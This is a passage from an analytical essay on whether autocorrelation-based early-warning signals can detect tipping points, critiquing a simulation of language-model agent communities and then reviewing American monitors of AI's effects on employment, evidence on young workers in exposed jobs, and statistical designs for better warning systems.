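Differences between runs may explain the very high values. Suppose the community in each run fluctuates around its own average with an autocorrelation of 0.8, which means a recovery time of between four and five steps. If the variance between these averages is ten times the variance within each run, measuring all deviations from one overall average gives an autocorrelation of 0.98. Starting populations ranged from 3 to 33, which could easily have produced such differences. The four figures may then reflect how widely the runs were spread and be a poor measure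 of how quickly any of them recovered.

Sampling error is another concern. Zhang and colleagues drew 5,320 pairs of successive values for each condition, 21,280 in all. The entire study, including many other experiments, had only about 14,300 steps, so they must have drawn many pairs more than once. The table shows how many standard errors each autocorrelation would lie from the baseline if the data were equivalent to one continuous record of the given length.

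| Condition | 5,320 distinct steps | 1,000 distinct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without benevolence | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Without power | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Without tradition | 5.9 | 2.6 |

The difference for power is within sampling error in both cases. The difference for benevolence is uncertain, and only the difference for tradition looks fairly reliable. These figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because many short runs with different starting points are less informative than one continuous record.

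Collapses became more common without benevolence and without power, and rarer without tradition, as the autocorrelations would suggest. But the researchers left every collapsing run out of the autocorrelation calculation, so they did not show a signal preceding collapse in any individual community. They also kept the values fixed within each run. The result is therefore closer to the yeast experiment, which compared populations at fixed distances from a tipping point, than to a warning that develops over time.

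The cause of the lower, unstable equilibrium is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues intended the factories to need a minimum number of workers, but their formula gives a lone worker 18 per cent of a factory's maximum output and each of six workers only about 8 per cent. Small communities should therefore have more food per agent. If they do have a tipping point, it must come from the agents' behaviour, such as attacks, or from chance deaths.

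Zhang and colleagues caution that the thresholds depend on the language model, and that they deliberately made resources scarce. A stronger test would run simulated communities for several hundred steps, slowly increase the share of residents who reject benevolence in some and keep it constant in others, and count how often autocorrelation rose in each group before any collapse. This would be feasible because the whole study used about 1.3 billion tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), and simulations, unlike human societies, can be rerun.

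## Data now collected on AI's effects on work

Researchers can't rerun a national labour market as Zhang and colleagues could rerun their community of AI agents, but payroll companies and unemployment offices collect data on it every month. Three American projects combine workforce records with estimates of which jobs AI could do. Their developers describe the results as leading indicators or early signs of AI's effects on employment.

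| Monitor | What it measures | How often | What would count as an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries Dashboard (Stanford) | Employees in a fixed set of firms, by age and AI exposure | Monthly | No set level; readers compare the groups |
| California AI-Unemployment Tracker | New claims for unemployment benefit, by AI exposure | Monthly | No set level; staff compare each change with recent fluctuations |
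| Iceberg Index | Share of wages paid for skills that AI tools can perform | One baseline, with no schedule for updates | Nothing; it maps exposure only |

### What the three monitors measure

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes the Canaries Dashboard with the research arm of ADP, the largest American payroll processor. At its launch the dashboard covered about 25,000 firms with five years of ADP records. In November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, these firms employed 4.6 million workers whose occupations were known. The lab ranks more than 730 occupations by their exposure to AI, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues, who estimated how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help people finish in half the time. It then splits the occupations into five groups of equal number. The most exposed group contains 38 per cent of employment and the least exposed 6 per cent.

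The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses rules set in advance to grade 12 national statistics for signs that AI is causing explosive economic growth. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two was the share of income that goes to owners of capital, which has been rising for a long time. Even a rule set in advance can therefore count an old trend as evidence of AI's effects.

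The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) uses applications for unemployment benefit. Applicants choose their last occupation from a list, and the tracker gives that occupation two scores. The first is the estimate of potential exposure that Stanford also uses, and the second reflects how often people use Anthropic's Claude for the occupation's tasks. The lab classes occupations in the top quarter of each score as highly exposed. In October 2026, the three-month average of applications from these occupations fell by 1.3 per cent on the first score, to 49,800, and by 2.0 per cent on the second, to 64,500. The lab judged both changes to be within the range of recent fluctuations, but the tracker does not include the limits of that range.

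The Office of the Governor of California called the tracker "an early warning system" in *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026). Ben Hyman, who co-wrote the report on the tracker, more cautiously described the findings as "an early signal, not a call for any particular policy response" in Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026).

Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, checked whether the tracker could detect layoffs they already knew about. They chose six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI. Claims from these employers' staff were about 100 a week before the layoffs and jumped in the week they happened. About 58 per cent of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. The claims data can therefore register a mass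 layoff soon after it happens. The test doesn't show any warning before the event, and it cannot give a false-alarm rate because the researchers knew where and when to look.

The Iceberg Index measures the wages paid for skills that AI tools can perform, not actual job losses. In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) matched more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills used in 923 occupations. They put the total at 11.7 per cent of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion. In Tennessee it was 11.6 per cent, although the state's technology jobs, where most AI use is visible, accounted for only 1.3 per cent. According to MIT Media Lab's *The Labor Market has an Iceberg Problem* (2026), Tennessee chose the index in its 2026 action plan as its official way of tracking how AI affects the state's workers.

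Chopra and colleagues compare the index to a map of earthquake zones and say it does not predict job losses or when firms will adopt AI. The index could rise because its developers added new tools to their catalogue, even if no employer had bought them. They tested it against Claude usage by sorting the states into three groups on each measure, and 69 per cent of states fell into the same group on both. Random sorting would match a little over a third of them. But the test used only the technology jobs, which make up 2.2 per cent of wages nationally, so it provides little evidence about the office and financial work that makes up most of the index.

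### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest sign of change so far is among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP records up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had grown by about 4 per cent since November 2022, compared with 6 per cent across the whole sample. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of the exposed young workers was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as that of young workers in less exposed occupations. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

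The gap came mainly from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Employment fell most where people used AI to do tasks for them, and showed no similar fall where they mostly used it as a collaborator. AI would produce this pattern if it were replacing some junior work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that their results are descriptive and do not establish the cause.

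The table gives their estimates of how much less employment grew for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Other differences between occupations taken into account | Gap, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
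| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 | −19 to 1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to 3 |

Education is the most serious alternative explanation. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, for instance, employers would have hired fewer of them for jobs that need a degree even without AI. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates, 18 and 9 points, as a range.

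The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs early in the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020, and had returned to its earlier level by November 2022. An analyst watching for a downward trend would have found one before ChatGPT was released. But relative employment then kept falling for more than three years, which a simple return to normal would not explain.

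Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the interval included zero. Results from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, but differ for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. Young people might also have found similar jobs at firms outside the ADP sample, which has few very small firms.

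The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists several other studies that find little or no effect. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment in the national household survey, and Eckhardt and Goldschlag found no effect on the labour market as a whole. These results are compatible with the ADP findings. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of the dashboard's sample in November 2022, so even the full gap amounts to less than 1 per cent of total employment.

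Two other studies are harder to reconcile with AI as the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP data and still found a link with AI exposure, so the disagreement may come from the data. In support of AI as the cause, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not.

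California's claims data also show no statewide rise linked to AI exposure. Highly exposed occupations produced 27.8 per cent of claims in 2017–19 and 30.3 per cent in 2023–25, but Hyman and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant. Claims did rise among some groups. For workers with a bachelor's degree who were in highly exposed jobs, they rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. The end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom may help explain the 2023 rise, but it is less likely to explain why claims were still high three years later.

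The California tracker would probably miss the change that Stanford found. Someone who is never hired has no job to lose and files no claim, and many young workers who do lose a job have not worked long enough to qualify for benefits. Flat claims data is therefore weak evidence that young people are unaffected.

### Levels and recovery

All three monitors track a level, a trend or a degree of exposure. An indicator of critical slowing down would instead track how quickly employment returns to normal after a disturbance. The main publications on the monitors report no recovery rates or trends in autocorrelation, so they provide no evidence for or against slowing.

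Tracking the number of jobs in an occupation can miss a change in how quickly it recovers from layoffs. Suppose one occupation loses 3 per cent of its jobs every year but recovers from any unexpected layoffs within two months. Another keeps the same number of jobs, but its recovery time lengthens from two months to ten. A chart of employment would show a decline only in the first occupation, but according to the theory, the second might be approaching a tipping point.

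Fewer jobs for young people is a harm whether or not a tipping point exists. The shortfall in employment among young workers exposed to AI may simply be growing in proportion to the use of AI. It reached 15 per cent by July 2025, an average of about 0.5 percentage points a month since ChatGPT's release, and then grew by about 0.4 points a month to 19 per cent in June 2026. If each job loss were causing more, one might expect the growth to accelerate. It has not, although two periods are too few to rule out such an effect.

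Calculating autocorrelation from the headcounts could also create a false alarm. Suppose 3 per cent of an occupation's workers leave each month and employers hire a roughly constant number of people. The extra headcount from a one-off hiring surge then shrinks by 3 per cent a month, which gives a recovery time of about 33 months and an autocorrelation of 0.97. If the share leaving drops to 2 per cent, the recovery time rises to 50 months and the autocorrelation to 0.98. Both rise because people are staying in their jobs longer, even though employment is no closer to a tipping point.

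Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that hiring and departures have both fallen since 2022 across age groups and levels of exposure to AI. This lower turnover may be making headcounts recover more slowly. An analyst who found slower recovery would need to show that lower turnover couldn't explain all of it.

### Two years compared with two years

The records since ChatGPT's release are also very short, with 48 monthly observations from November 2022 to October 2026. An analyst could split them into two 24-month windows and check whether lag-1 autocorrelation rose from the first to the second.

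For a series of n observations with autocorrelation φ, the standard error of the estimate is approximately √((1 − φ²)/n). If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the standard error of the difference is

√((1 − 0.5²)/24 + (1 − 0.7²)/24) ≈ 0.23.

The rise of 0.2 is smaller than its standard error. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, nearly 40 per cent of the time. Yet a real rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would mean the recovery time had almost doubled, from 1.4 to 2.8 months. The second estimate would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, which implies a recovery time of more than eight months.

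Weekly data would help surprisingly little. The table shows the same change in recovery time with more frequent observations and with longer windows.

| Each window | Rise in autocorrelation | Standard error of the rise | Rise divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months, sampled monthly | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| 24 months, sampled weekly | 0.85 to 0.92 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| 120 months, sampled monthly | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.10 | 2.0 |

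Weekly sampling more than quadruples the number of observations, but the labour market goes through the same number of recoveries. Even with the windows in the last row, which cover 20 years in total, the test would miss a real change of this size about half the time.

California's published averages would make the problem worse. Each three-month average shares two of its three months with the next, so even random monthly claims would have an autocorrelation of 0.67 after averaging. If the autocorrelation of the monthly figures rose from 0.5 to 0.7, that of the averages would rise only from 0.84 to 0.90. The averages also delay evidence of a change. If claims jumped by 30 per cent and stayed there, the published figure would rise by 10 per cent in the first month and take three months to show the full increase. An analyst should therefore use the monthly counts.

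These calculations assume that only the recovery rate changes, which is unlikely over these four years because AI itself has changed quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a rise in its score on a set of software-engineering problems from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024, largely within the first window. The exposure scores that Stanford uses come from GPT-4, so some occupations in the "less exposed" groups may have become exposed since, which would make the comparison group less and less useful. Updating the scores would fix this but would move occupations between groups, which could cause a jump in the series without any change in employment.

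The data also change between updates, because the California Policy Lab may revise earlier months as late claims arrive and Stanford moves its five-year window forward every month, which changes the set of firms. Seasonal adjustment can reverse the direction of a result. The September 2026 update for California reported a modest increase in highly exposed claims after adjustment, while the unadjusted averages had fallen by 4.4 per cent on one measure and 9.1 per cent on the other.

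Governments and employers may also respond to what they see or expect. California launched its tracker as part of an executive order on preparing workers for AI. If training programmes help people find new jobs faster, recovery could speed up while the pressure from AI keeps growing. MIT Media Lab describes employers laying off workers before AI's effects arrive, which would slow recovery.

### Designs that could work better

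Nobody has yet shown that the designs suggested below would give a useful warning of an AI-driven regime shift. They use methods that worked in other fields and are meant to avoid the most obvious problems of relying on a single short record.

Comparing many occupations or hundreds of local labour markets would give an analyst some of the replication that made r/place so informative. If 100 occupations each gave an estimate with a standard error of 0.23, and their errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of 0.023. But interest rates and recessions affect all occupations, so their errors would probably be correlated. If the correlation between each pair of errors were 0.2, the standard error of the average would be 0.10, the same as for about five independent occupations, and adding more occupations would hardly reduce it.

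The analyst should therefore subtract the change in similar but less exposed occupations, much as Carpenter and colleagues compared Peter Lake with Paul Lake. Differences in when AI was adopted might also help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell furthest, by about 19 per cent, in the states that used Claude most relative to the size of their workforce, and least in the states that used it least. The states with the most AI use probably differ in other ways, including the size of their technology industries. The same comparison could be made for recovery instead of employment levels, using data from before 2022 to show how often it gives a false alarm.

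Large layoffs are shocks that happen often, and public notices give their dates. An analyst could measure recovery from them directly, instead of inferring it from small fluctuations, by recording what share of the affected workers still had no job six months later. This would require linking the layoff notices to later payroll or earnings records, because a person who stops claiming benefits may have found work or given up looking.

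The number of layoff events would matter more than the number of workers. Suppose the share of workers without a job after six months has a standard deviation of 15 points across layoff events, and AI raises the average from 40 to 50 per cent. With six events before the change and six after, the standard error of the difference is 8.7 points, so the 10-point rise could easily be chance. With 30 before and 30 after, the standard error is 3.9 points, so the rise is unlikely to be chance.

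Comparing highly exposed workers with less exposed workers from the same layoff would also remove much of the effect of the local economy. Slower re-employment could still have causes other than a loss of stability, such as the lower turnover described above. Officials could still use the result to judge whether unemployment benefits last long enough for people to find new work.

**Officials should set the threshold and the response in advance.** California divides its claims by 14 regions and 20 industries. If staff checked these 34 series every month, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each series at each check, they could expect about 20 false alarms a year. Requiring the same series to cross the threshold in two successive quarters would cut this to about one every three years if the quarters were independent. Labour data are correlated from one quarter to the next, so false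 alarms would be more frequent than that, and officials should estimate the rate from past records before choosing the threshold. They would also need to know how rare real shifts are, because when shifts are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings false.

Choosing the measure in advance also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues originally put the relative decline for exposed young workers at 13 per cent for July 2025, using a regression that adjusted for changes at individual firms. They now emphasise a simpler comparison, which gives 15 per cent for the same month. They explain the change and have good reasons for it, but a government with a threshold of 14 per cent would have acted on the second measure but not the first. Keeping a copy of each month's data as first published would let researchers check later whether the rule would have worked with the figures officials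 had at the time.

The first response could be cheap and easy to reverse. For example, a state might agree to pay for extra training places in a region if highly exposed workers there took significantly longer to find new jobs than less exposed workers for two quarters in a row. If several regions qualified, the state could introduce the places in a random order and compare re-employment in the regions that got them first with re-employment in those still waiting.
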